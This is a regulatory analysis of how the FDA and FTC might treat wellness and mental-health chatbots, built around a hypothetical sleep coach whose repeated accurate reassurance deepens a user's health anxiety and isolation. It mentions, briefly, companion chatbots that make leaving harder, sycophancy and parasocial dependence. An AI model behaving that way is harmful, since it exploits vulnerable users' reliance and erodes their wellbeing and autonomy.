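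The FDA also suggests that companies consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, because special rules for those products may indicate a risk that needs controlling. For the sleep coach, the obvious comparison is with computerised behavioural therapy devices. The FDA's *Classification of the Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device for Psychiatric Disorders* (2017) put these in class II, with special controls. *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* (21 CFR 882.5801) requires makers to provide clinical data, test the software and warn patients and doctors that the device is not a standalone therapy. Pamela Scott, an FDA official responsible for psychiatric devices, listed six prescription products of this type for the agency's advisers in November 2025. Two are close to the sleep coach, one treating chronic insomnia and the other generalised anxiety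 disorder.

Whether the sleep coach and the prescription devices are the same type of product depends on how one describes the type. "Software that uses behavioural techniques to improve sleep" covers the coach, but "prescription treatment for a psychiatric disorder" does not. The narrower description is closer to the regulation. It also fits the main risk the FDA lists for these devices, which is that the treatment doesn't work and the patient's condition gets worse. Someone who merely sleeps badly loses much less if a coach doesn't work.

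That reply doesn't resolve the concern that using the product can itself cause harm. For a related type of device, software that treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, Scott lists frustration, emotional reactions, poorer sleep and "screen addiction" among the risks. The FDA has already accepted that software can harm people through use alone, and that special controls should address this harm. Those products are treatments, but the risk of screen addiction probably doesn't depend on having a diagnosis.

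On the other hand, every product that the FDA names as too risky acts physically on the body, by light, electricity, an implant or a needle. Music to "soothe and relax" passes the test. So does an app that records workouts. The FDA acknowledges that the records could be inaccurate, but without a disease claim it does not consider the technology a safety risk. If soothing words could fail the test, meditation recordings might fail too. The agency does not seem to regard language models as hazardous in themselves either. The Congressional Research Service found no generative device on the FDA's list, but Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that in December 2025 the agency quietly cleared a diabetes app whose maker says it uses language models to talk to patients. The FDA classified the app by its function, alongside drug dose calculators.

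The wording would allow the FDA to find that a conversation fails the test, but that would be surprising because the test was written with lasers in mind. The agency would have a stronger case against a specific design, such as a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving, than against chatbots in general.

Whether the sleep coach passes A3 may not matter, because the FDA's policy has a risk test but the statutory exclusion does not. If the coach failed, it would lose the policy's protection but still not be a device, as long as its purpose was unrelated to disease. A competitor that advertised the same coach as a way to live well with anxiety could not rely on the exclusion, so it would have to pass the risk test because it had acknowledged its anxious users.

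### WHOOP and the 2026 revision

The FDA's dispute with WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, shows how much discretion the agency has. The band's Blood Pressure Insights feature gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP maintained that this was wellness software and fell within the statutory exclusion. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) of July 14 rejected that argument because the agency considered a blood pressure estimate "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company said about it. The agency also discounted WHOOP's disclaimers, citing evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. FDA Law Blog's *Blood Pressure Rising* objected that this turned the long-standing link between a product's claims and its legal status "on its head".

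Applied to chatbots, the FDA's reasoning would exclude much of what they do from the wellness exemption. Telling someone whether her palpitations are dangerous is surely as close to diagnosis as giving her a blood pressure reading. But the wristband feature produces the same kind of output every time, while a chatbot's output depends on what the user brings up. The FDA had also already cleared other blood pressure monitors that made no mention of disease, and it has no comparable record of clearing chatbots.

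The FDA added that, in any case, the feature would not be low risk, although it is neither invasive nor implanted and the agency raised no concern about its sensor. The FDA's concern was that a falsely low reading could give someone with hypertension "inappropriate reassurance", and that a delay in treatment could end in a stroke or heart failure. This is the best evidence that information alone can fail the risk test. But the FDA feared harm through advice, where reassurance does damage because it is false. The sleep coach's reassurance is true, and nothing in the letter suggests that the FDA was considering harm from true reassurance.

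Less than six months later, the agency reissued its wellness guidance with a new example, a wristband that reports blood pressure among other measurements. The wristband counts as low risk if its maker has validated the readings and doesn't imply a medical use. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the case in June 2026. The agency did not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified version, given the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling. It didn't concede that the feature was never a device, so WHOOP's argument about the statutory exclusion remains unresolved. Officials with a stricter view of chatbots could use the same discretion to enforce device requirements against them.

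Most of the guidance stayed the same, including the two categories of claim and the limits on invasive, implanted and hazardous products. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) notes that the FDA's online meeting to explain the revision took less than half an hour. The main change is that products with non-invasive sensors can now qualify under certain conditions. A wellness product may also suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is out of range, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The guidance does not mention chatbots or generative AI, even though the FDA's advisers had spent a day discussing them two months earlier.

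The FDA now lists features that disqualify a product from the policy, including references to specific diseases in its "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality". The agency probably meant the list for sensors, since it comes in a passage about them and a general ban on naming diseases would contradict the FDA's own examples about migraine and anxiety. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* presents these features as exclusions for wellness products generally. On that reading, a chatbot could lose the protection of the policy by answering a question about heart disease, because its replies are its user interface. A cautious company might therefore instruct its chatbot to avoid naming diseases, which would give users vaguer answers.

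### Apps for coping skills

An app for people with a diagnosed disorder will often fall outside the wellness policy. Some of these apps are separately protected by the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), which lists software that may be a device but that the agency does not intend to regulate. The "Skill of the Day" app that Guerrieri described is on this list. Daily motivational tips for reducing stress were also on the list until the Cures Act removed them from the device definition.

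This protection probably would not cover a generative chatbot. A developer can check a library of thirty breathing exercises before release, but a chatbot that chooses an exercise, explains it and discusses the results with an anxious patient is closer to the computerised therapy that the FDA puts in class II. Support for coping must become treatment somewhere between the two, and the example of a daily skill gives little help in finding where.

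The general principle behind the device software policy also fits harm through behaviour poorly. The FDA says it focuses on device software that could endanger a patient if it did not work as intended. The sleep coach harms its user while working as intended, by answering promptly, accurately and kindly.

### Ash and a chatbot for "mental wellness"

Ash is a useful test because its maker, Slingshot AI, has thought about behaviour. In its presentation to the FDA's advisers, the company described Ash as a consumer wellbeing app for daily struggles, built on "the first foundation model for psychology". It states on its website that Ash isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders. The FDA's list of general wellness subjects includes stress but not relationships or loneliness, though a promise to help with those hardly suggests a medical purpose. Based on these statements, Ash probably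 falls within the statutory exclusion.

Slingshot said it designed Ash to discourage heavy use, by not supporting endless conversations and encouraging users to spend time with other people. In one of its examples, a tired user wants to keep chatting at three in the morning. A general assistant offers four kinds of late-night conversation, while Ash suggests getting some rest. In another, a user with OCD worries about being able to wash their hands on a trip. The general assistant lists sanitisers and rest stops, which could help the user carry out a compulsion. Ash asks about the trip and how the user has managed travel before.

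The company chose these examples, and each shows a single reply. The features they illustrate address the right problem, but the wellness exemption neither requires nor rewards them. If Slingshot removed them all, its answers to A1 and A2 would stay the same, and its answer to A3 probably would too.

Slingshot also reported a ten-week study with New York University in which 72% of users became less lonely and 75% felt more socially connected. The results included no figures for a comparison group, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The exemption did not require Slingshot to provide any of this evidence.

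The same wellness description did not keep Ash available in Britain. In January, Aguilar (2026) reported for the health news site STAT that Slingshot had told British users it was withdrawing Ash over concerns that the app broke British rules. According to Aguilar, companies have little room in Britain to avoid device law by calling a product wellness. This is somewhat surprising because British regulators also determine a product's purpose mainly from what its manufacturer says. However, Slingshot withdrew Ash by its own decision, not because a regulator had ruled that it is a device.

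Spring Health's chatbot is nearer the boundary. Graupensperger and colleagues call it a "mental wellness chatbot", but they built it to support adults with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression and measured its success with standard questionnaires for both. However, they instructed it to avoid diagnosis and prescriptive advice, and it followed no set treatment programme.

That was a prototype in a research study, so nobody had yet advertised it to the public. If Spring Health sold it as a way to unwind after work, the statutory exclusion might apply. If the advertisements said that relaxation may help people live well with anxiety, the company would have to rely on the FDA's policy. Quoting the fall in depression scores, the only one of these claims with evidence behind it, would carry the greatest legal risk, because the FDA could reasonably call the app an unauthorised treatment.

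### The case for leaving these products alone

The case for the exemption begins with people who would otherwise get no help. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues that these products offer general coping skills rather than treatment, cost little and are available at any hour, in a country with too few mental health professionals. Companies that register a device with the FDA pay $11,423 a year, on top of what they spend on evidence and paperwork. A well-funded start-up could afford the fee, but the evidence costs far more, and a small company may not survive the wait.

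Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* that Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that had operated in more than 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval. It closed partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it, and partly because it faced competition from chatbots whose makers never applied. Most companies that had earlier sought approval for mental health software without AI went bankrupt during the process or soon after it. Requiring authorisation may therefore just leave fewer people with any such software to use.

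There is also an argument from autonomy. Adults may buy a self-help book, keep a diary or ring the same friend every night without anyone first proving it is good for them. Some of these habits do harm, but a free society mostly lets people find that out for themselves. OpenAI estimates that only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users show signs of unhealthy attachment. A rule that delayed or removed a chatbot for everyone would deprive many people of something they value to protect a few.

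Substitution seems to me the most persuasive argument of all.

If the FDA cracked down on dedicated wellbeing apps, their users would probably turn to general assistants, which are designed for something else and which most of the users in Bernaerts and colleagues' surveys had already tried. The regulation would burden the companies that had built in limits on late-night use.

The weak point in this case is the claim that such chatbots are only for wellness. Reason cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot users as a benefit that regulation would threaten. But the researchers tested Therabot on people with depression and other clinical problems, so the result suggests that a chatbot can treat illness, which conflicts with the view that chatbots do nothing medical.

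Some of the 24 experts whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed compared wellness chatbots to nutritional supplements, which promise little and carry little risk. Others thought that treating chatbots this way was not responsible enough. The comparison holds only if the risk is small, and nobody has shown that it is when people talk to a chatbot daily for months.

Patients' advocates want a much wider definition of a medical device. Isaac, Dave and Adirim (2026), in *Managing vulnerability*, report on a discussion among fifteen patients, clinicians and researchers, and call the wellness label a "framing loophole". They doubt that a disclaimer will stop a young adult in distress from asking for medical advice, and the FDA reached a similar view of WHOOP's disclaimers. They propose counting any AI tool that can process health-related data as a medical device. That definition would cover every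 general-purpose assistant and any email program that can summarise a doctor's message.

Access and cost are strong reasons not to require a clinical trial before anyone can download a sleep coach, but weaker reasons against cheaper measures, such as having the company count how often a user repeats a question. The autonomy argument might even favour such measures, because the user may never learn that repeatedly asking is making her fear worse, whereas a friend she rang every night would eventually point out that she had asked before.

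## How the FDA would assess risk in a conversation

If the sleep coach's maker started selling it as a treatment for chronic insomnia, it would become a medical device, and the FDA would review it before sale. The reviewers could still miss the coach's effect on its anxious user. The FDA's advisers have named dependence as a risk of therapy chatbots, but the risk framework the agency floated in 2026 rates software by the harm its incorrect outputs could do, and the coach's outputs are correct.

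### What the advisers thought of a therapy chatbot

At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA gave its advisers a hypothetical patient and product to consider. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depressive disorder who is sometimes tearful under growing stress and has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

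The advisers liked the prospect of earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. Most of the risks they raised were failures such as invented facts or missed signs of self-harm, but the FDA's minutes also list "potential overuse or dependence". The advisers wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, and to agree a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also suggested that the chatbot limit screen time and that its label warn against overuse.

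They asked for evidence from stronger comparisons than a waiting list, measures of how patients function in daily life, and a staged evaluation that begins under clinicians' supervision. They added that the relationship between patients' engagement with such a chatbot and their recovery may not be well understood. This matters for harm through behaviour because app developers often treat frequent use as a good sign, and by that measure the forty questions a day from the sleep coach's user would count as a good sign too.

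The FDA then asked about three over-the-counter versions of the chatbot. The first would be for people already diagnosed with depression, the second would also make the diagnosis, and the third would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The advisers thought all three were much riskier than the prescription product, and would consider the first only for mild depression. They also warned that users might treat the chatbot as a person and develop "unhealthy parasocial relationships", meaning one-sided emotional bonds. When FDA staff raised the idea of prescribing a chatbot to depressed children, the eleven advisers sat in silence, according to the legal news service Law360. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said the chair, Ami Bhatt.

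Clinician oversight would help the sleep coach's user only if the clinician saw the right information. A doctor who saw a daily count of her questions would probably ring her, but one who saw only a sample of the replies would not. The advisers wanted prescribers to have information about how patients use the chatbot, but an over-the-counter product has no prescriber.

Attachment was harder to deal with. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose bonds with AI tools had undermined their intention to see more people. Bhatt asked Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, whether it helps to remind users that a chatbot isn't human. Jacobson said Therabot continually signals that it is a tool. Tom Maddox, one of the advisers, doubted that reminders are enough and thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. Jacobson replied that some bond is to be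 expected in therapy, and that a good design directs it towards treatment rather than companionship. That aim is sensible but would be difficult to check, because the warmth that keeps a patient doing the exercises may also bring him back for comfort.

### The FDA's risk grid

Patricia Arean, a former official at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested at the same meeting that regulators could oversee chatbots much as professions license clinicians, such as by reviewing transcripts or simulated sessions. The FDA proposed something similar for generative AI devices in general nine months later, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper "does not represent draft or final guidance", and the agency does not address whether it has the legal authority to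 do what it describes.

The FDA begins with a grid for rating each function of a device. One axis is how directive or autonomous the function is. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the four positions on this axis, and the table gives the sleep-coach equivalent of each.

| Position on the activity axis | What a sleep coach might do |
|---|---|
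| Gives information without directing action | Explains that stress can cause palpitations |
| Gives information that directs action | Tells the user to go to hospital tonight |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Drafts a prescription for a doctor to approve |
| Acts autonomously | Changes the dose of her sleeping pills |

The other axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that prepares companies for FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though both only provide information. The FDA might expect more evidence the more autonomous the function is and the worse the possible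 consequence.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard that device makers use to manage risk. Under that standard, makers estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The grid's activity axis roughly represents likelihood, because when a device acts alone, there may be nobody to catch its mistakes.

The FDA would judge how directive advice is by its substance. Advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words like "should", and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA may also rate a function as riskier when it is for patients than when it is for doctors, because patients are less able to spot an error.

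### Where the sleep coach falls on the grid

The coach's usual reply about palpitations is mostly information, but it answers a question about the user's own symptom and tells her when to see a doctor. Reviewers would probably place it between the first two positions on the activity axis.

The reply would rank fairly high on the consequence axis. If her palpitations came from a dangerous heart condition, "usually harmless" could keep her from urgently needed care, as in the FDA's example of chest pain. The FDA would therefore scrutinise the coach closely, but for a harm it isn't causing, because the axis measures the consequence of relying on an incorrect output and she relies on correct ones. The coach's maker would have to show that it rarely reassures people who are really ill, and could show excellent results without changing anything for a user with a healthy heart.

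The FDA could avoid this problem by judging correctness against good clinical practice as well as the facts. A therapist treating health anxiety would regard the fortieth reassurance of the day as a mistake, even though it is true. The output would then count as incorrect, and the consequence would be the user's worsening anxiety.

Reviewers could reach that judgement only if they could see the other 39 replies. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering the risk of chatbots over realistic courses of conversation, which would help. But its stated concern is a conversation that starts with information and drifts into telling the user what to do, and the coach's conversations don't drift.

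ISO 14971 might serve her better than the grid does. The standard covers hazards in normal use as well as faults, so a company that thought of repeated reassurance would have to list it as a risk and try to control it. Pamela Scott of the FDA told the advisers that makers of therapy chatbots should apply the standard throughout a product's life. Scott's examples of hazards were missed crises, misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content. A company working from a list like that and a grid about incorrect outputs could easily overlook the risk of a chatbot repeating a correct answer too often.

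The FDA does recognise anxiety as a harm of cautious advice in one case. Hall Render reports that the agency is considering the wasted care, anxiety and loss of trust that can result when a device sends people to care they don't need (over-escalation). But a company might respond by having its chatbot reassure people more.

The activity axis also leaves out users' attachment to a product. A companion chatbot sold as a treatment for loneliness might only talk, so it would rank near the bottom however attached its users became.

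### Exams for chatbots

The FDA's proposed tests come closer to addressing harm through behaviour. They are modelled on the way doctors qualify, with an exam first ("benchmarking") and then something like supervised practice ("clinical confirmation"). Companies would test the finished product rather than the language model underneath it. That is the right choice because this kind of harm depends heavily on what the company adds to the model, such as memory, alerts and instructions about tone.

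Innolitics lists ten areas for the exam. The FDA wants companies to examine, among other things, resistance to over-reassurance, emotional manipulation, coercive language and long conversations. On a quick reading, this looks like an attempt to cover harm through behaviour.

The headings these items appear under suggest something narrower. Over-reassurance is listed under recognising emergencies, so the FDA probably means a chatbot that calms someone who needs an ambulance. Emotional manipulation is listed beside adversarial prompts, under staying within the product's scope, so the manipulator may well be a user who pleads with the chatbot until it breaks its rules. Long conversations are listed under reliability, where the usual concern is whether answers stay accurate as a chat gets longer. Coercive language, listed under communication, most naturally refers to how a chatbot treats people.

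A reviewer could still read the headings broadly. A test for manipulation could easily include the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues used, and a test for over-reassurance could include true reassurance. But a company that wanted to do the minimum could read the headings narrowly and leave both out.

Clinical confirmation has five forms, from a review of old patient data up to a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients who use the device. In one intermediate form, shadow deployment, the device produces replies that nobody uses in the patient's care. This can safely reveal wrong answers but not the sleep coach's harm, because users cannot come to depend on replies they never see. Another form uses trained actors, but it could also miss the harm, because an actor can play an anxious user for an afternoon without becoming more anxious. Only a prospective study lasting months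 could show whether real users get worse, but the FDA says that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case".

### How to score a conversation

The FDA wants companies to set their methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and to use expert graders who are independent of both the company and the model's developer. It would accept another language model as a grader on the same condition.

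Suppose the coach's maker runs 200 conversations with simulated users, and independent graders mark each conversation as a whole. The results here are invented.

| Simulated user | Conversations | What the coach must do | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once whether palpitations are harmless | 50 | Answer accurately | 50 |
| Asks twenty times over five evenings | 100 | By the fifth time, turn from her heart to her worry | 4 |
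| Asks twenty times, then says she has fainted | 50 | Tell her to get medical help promptly | 49 |

The second row contains 100 × 20 = 2,000 replies. If ten of them included a factual error, graders who marked each reply separately would give the coach 99.5%, whereas graders who mark whole conversations give it 4% on the same transcripts.

The other rows catch bad fixes. A coach that refused to discuss symptoms would fail the first row, and one that attributed every later question to anxiety would fail the third. The maker should also have to pass each row separately, because otherwise it could raise its overall score by adding more easy conversations.

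Even if the coach passed all fifty of the fainting conversations, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, by a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the maker would need about 300 conversations without a failure. The simulated user must also react to what the coach tells her, or she would keep asking even after a reply that would have helped a real person to stop.

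Setting the pass mark is the hardest part. Lenz objects that the FDA discusses how to measure devices against acceptance criteria but not how companies should work out the design requirements behind those criteria. Clinical guidelines usually provide these for a drug dose, but none specifies how often a chatbot may reassure someone, so "by the fifth time" in the table is a guess. For open-ended replies, the FDA suggests a comparison with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician. But no clinician answers the same patient forty times a day, so there is no normal practice to compare the coach with.

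### Which chatbots, and who answers for them

All this applies only to medical devices, and the FDA's paper does not explain which chatbots are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue for developers and quotes the agency's remark that some or all of the generative tools now in healthcare "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight". The FDA also does not match parts of the grid to the three device classes or to particular amounts of evidence. Crowell & Moring advises companies that have treated their chatbots as outside device law to reconsider. That may be prudent, but the FDA has not changed the law or its policy, and a coach sold only for better sleep would probably never be assessed with the grid or the exam.

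People at the November meeting had already argued over the boundary between wellness tools and mental health devices. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research organisation NCHR, called the distinction flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that generative wellness products can remain low risk under the existing guidance and don't need overly prescriptive new rules.

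The FDA received more than 500 comments on the 2026 paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varying. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the business federation, supports the idea of a grid but wants the FDA to first determine whether each function is a device, taking account of the exclusion for wellness software. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples because companies might otherwise place similar products in different positions on the grid. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risk.

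The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. It thinks risk should depend on whether adequate safeguards apply before an output influences a clinical decision. The sleep coach does badly by that standard, since nobody reviews its replies before the user sees them. But the user is asking for comfort rather than making a clinical decision, and neither the Chamber's test nor the grid obviously covers that.

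Another objection, from the Chamber, is that a general "competency" exam might imply that software has human-like competence. The Chamber would rather have companies test defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. This is a fair warning about how people might interpret the results, and a list of tasks is also easier to score. But growing dependence isn't a failure at any one task, so a company that tested only tasks would miss it unless it deliberately added a test for whether users come to rely on the software.

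Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The case is even stronger for harm through behaviour, because a doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's notes, but usually only the company can see how often a patient talks to a chatbot at night.

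The most direct requests about behaviour came in earlier comments. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) asked for chatbot designs that prevent sycophancy and parasocial relationships, and for a trusted outside body to evaluate mental health chatbots. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, drew on research into how people use chatbots for emotional support. They argued that such use does not fit easily into the FDA's concepts of intended use and benefit-risk assessment. They said the agency should adapt its frameworks for devices that work through open-ended, relational conversation.

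### The cost of the device route

Many developers object that device review costs too much and takes too long. At the November meeting, the head of Kintsugi, which screens voices for signs of depression, described long regulatory cycles and uncertainty over who would pay for the product. The head of a small software firm asked for lower fees and clearer requirements for evidence. Innolitics warns that the cost of gathering evidence before sale can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. It would rather have the FDA rely less on that evidence and more on monitoring after sale, which the agency is considering.

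Woebot, which closed in 2025, is the obvious example. Cooper and colleagues attributed the closure to regulatory uncertainty and unapproved competitors, but neither reason shows that the review itself is too strict. Clearer requirements would address the uncertainty, and the FDA could address the unfair competition by acting against the unapproved competitors or by relaxing the rules for everyone. Still, any developer deciding whether to apply will have noticed that a company that tried to comply closed while others that didn't try kept selling their products.

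Authorisation doesn't guarantee income either. Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H told the advisers that insurers and other payers tend to cover prescription digital treatments the FDA has cleared, but do not yet cover conversational tools that work without a clinician. A chatbot maker could therefore pay for the trials, win authorisation and still not be reimbursed. The FDA cannot solve this by asking for less evidence, which might also make payers trust the product less.

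Critics of the industry reply that weak evidence also harms patients. Zuckerman argued that 510(k) review, which is based on similarity to an existing device, is inappropriate for these products and that the FDA should require randomised trials. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen also called for rigorous trials, and pointed out that the FDA had cleared digital devices on limited evidence before. In its testimony, Public Citizen described the chatbots as "highly concerning therapy substitutes" and asked why people with such serious diagnoses were refusing standard care. That is a good question about the health system, but asking it does little for a patient who has already refused therapy and may otherwise get no care.

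Abrams also worried that companies would use an FDA authorisation to defend themselves, making it harder for people to seek redress. If the agency had authorised the sleep coach because its individual replies were accurate, the maker could cite that decision against a user who sued over the forty a day.

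## Deception, unfairness and the public enforcement record

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against the sleep coach's maker if they show that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, even if the coach is not a medical device. Authorities have mostly accused chatbot companies of making false claims, failing to protect children or mishandling personal data, all of which are easier to prove than harm through behaviour. In 2026 several states also began suing over how chatbots behave.

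### The two tests

A company deceives consumers when its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. Presenting a chatbot as a licensed psychologist would qualify, and failing to disclose a serious danger might too.

A practice can be unfair without involving a falsehood. To establish unfairness under the Federal Trade Commission Act, an authority must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

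States have their own versions of these tests. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites the same three-part test and a looser one, which the Florida Supreme Court used in 2003. Under the looser test, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The "or" might let a judge condemn a practice as oppressive without weighing its benefits, so a state may have an easier case than the FTC would on the same facts.

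### Did the sleep coach's maker deceive anyone?

The company promises help with stress and sleep, and many of its users probably get it. The coach answers accurately and doesn't pretend to be a doctor. If the company never claimed that its product is safe for anxious people, the FTC would have to rely on the company's failure to tell users that repeatedly asking the same question can prolong a fear. That would be a reasonable charge if the company's records showed anxiety rising among its heaviest users while its advertisements promised calm. Without such records, the company could say it knew no more about this risk than anyone else.

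Florida's lawyers make a different argument against ChatGPT, alleging that its first-person pronouns and emotive language falsely represent it as having human characteristics. The same argument would cover the sleep coach, which tells its user that it understands why palpitations frighten her. But an adult who has downloaded a chatbot presumably knows what it is, and the harm may not depend on a mistake about its nature. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not significantly change how its agreement affected them. The sleep coach's user could know that she is talking to software and still feel better each time it answers.

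The usual remedy also fits poorly, because a company can often cure a deception by adding an honest notice, which would leave the coach's behaviour unchanged.

### Did it treat her unfairly?

The first difficulty is whether her distress counts as substantial injury. In a 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, but that unwarranted risks to health and safety may. The company would argue that her distress is only emotional, but the FTC would have the stronger argument because she has also stopped seeing her friends. If a clinician diagnosed health anxiety and she needed treatment, she would have a health injury and medical bills as evidence of it. A user who only felt a little lonelier would be a harder case, although the FTC also accepts that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial.

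The agency would then have to connect the injury to the coach. "Likely" injury is enough, so the agency need not wait until thousands of users are ill. But no study has tested whether reassurance from a chatbot maintains anxiety the way reassurance from people does, and the company would argue that she was getting worse anyway. The company's conversation logs might settle the point, and an investigator can demand them.

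People can avoid an injury only if they have reason to expect it and a practical way out. The company would argue that she could avoid the harm by closing the app whenever she likes. But on the first night she had no reason to think that a kind and accurate answer could hurt her. By the eighth week she may suspect it, but stopping has become hard, as it was for the patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed.

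It isn't obvious how much weight a court should give to dependence. Counting every strong habit as unavoidable would let the FTC regulate products like chocolate and online chess, but ignoring dependence would leave the people a product harms most without protection. One sensible middle course would be to look at what the company does to make leaving harder. On that approach, the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested would be hard to defend, because they work against a user's decision to leave. The sleep coach never does this, so its maker has a much better defence.

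Florida alleges that consumers cannot avoid ChatGPT's dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to tell them. A company could answer that argument with a clear warning. The sleep coach's maker, for example, could tell users that repeatedly seeking reassurance can make anxiety worse, then claim that anyone who continued had accepted the risk. Some users might heed the warning, but the one who asks about her heart forty times a day would probably read it and keep asking. To protect her, an authority would have to argue that dependence can leave a person unable to avoid a harm even when she understands it.

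Whether the benefits of a practice outweigh its harm can depend on how narrowly the authority defines the practice. Selling a sleep coach has large benefits if most users sleep better and few come to harm, but having the coach answer the same question about symptoms without any limit has small benefits. Suppose 100,000 people use the coach and 500 of them ask the same question more than five times in an evening. If the company changed the coach's approach only after the fifth time, the other 99,500 would not be affected. The authority could then leave their better sleep out of the calculation and compare the gains and losses for the 500.

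There are good reasons to design the limit carefully. Software that counts such questions needs a record of people's private worries, and it might wrongly steer someone with a new and dangerous symptom towards talking about stress. The company could still raise these drawbacks as objections, but they don't seem serious enough to justify having no limit.

An unfairness charge against the sleep coach is therefore arguable, and stronger than a deception charge. But it would need expert witnesses, the company's internal data and a judge who accepts that dependence can limit choice, and an agency with a fixed budget has plenty of easier cases to bring.

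### The FTC's questions to seven companies

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how such products may affect children's mental health.

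The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* covers advertising, safety and data handling, and gives each company 45 days to reply. The orders don't charge any company with harmful behaviour or anything else, because the agency issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

On September 30, 2026 the FTC confirmed a broader investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of reports by CBS News and ABC News, notes that neither broadcaster described the conduct under examination. The agency also plans to ask for information from METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates advanced AI systems. That suggests an interest in AI safety generally, so companionship may be only a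 small part of the investigation, or no part of it. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) relays reporting that officials are preparing to request documents and executives' testimony. These requests could reveal what companies know about their most dependent users, if they cover that subject.

The FTC has meanwhile finished simpler AI cases. In August 2026 it finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). The case did not involve chatbots. To bring such a case, the agency compares what a firm advertised with what it sold, and does not have to prove that a customer's mental health got worse.

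In July 2026 the agency also proposed a policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. If a state law led the sleep coach's maker to limit reassurance, the company could probably protect itself against a deception claim by telling users about the limit. Cautious lawyers might still advise against changing the coach.

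### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

On August 18, 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a tool for making chatbots. The investigation concerns suspected deceptive trade practices, including misleading marketing of the platforms as mental health tools (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children*, 2025). Paxton warned that vulnerable users, particularly children, could mistake the chatbots for qualified professionals.

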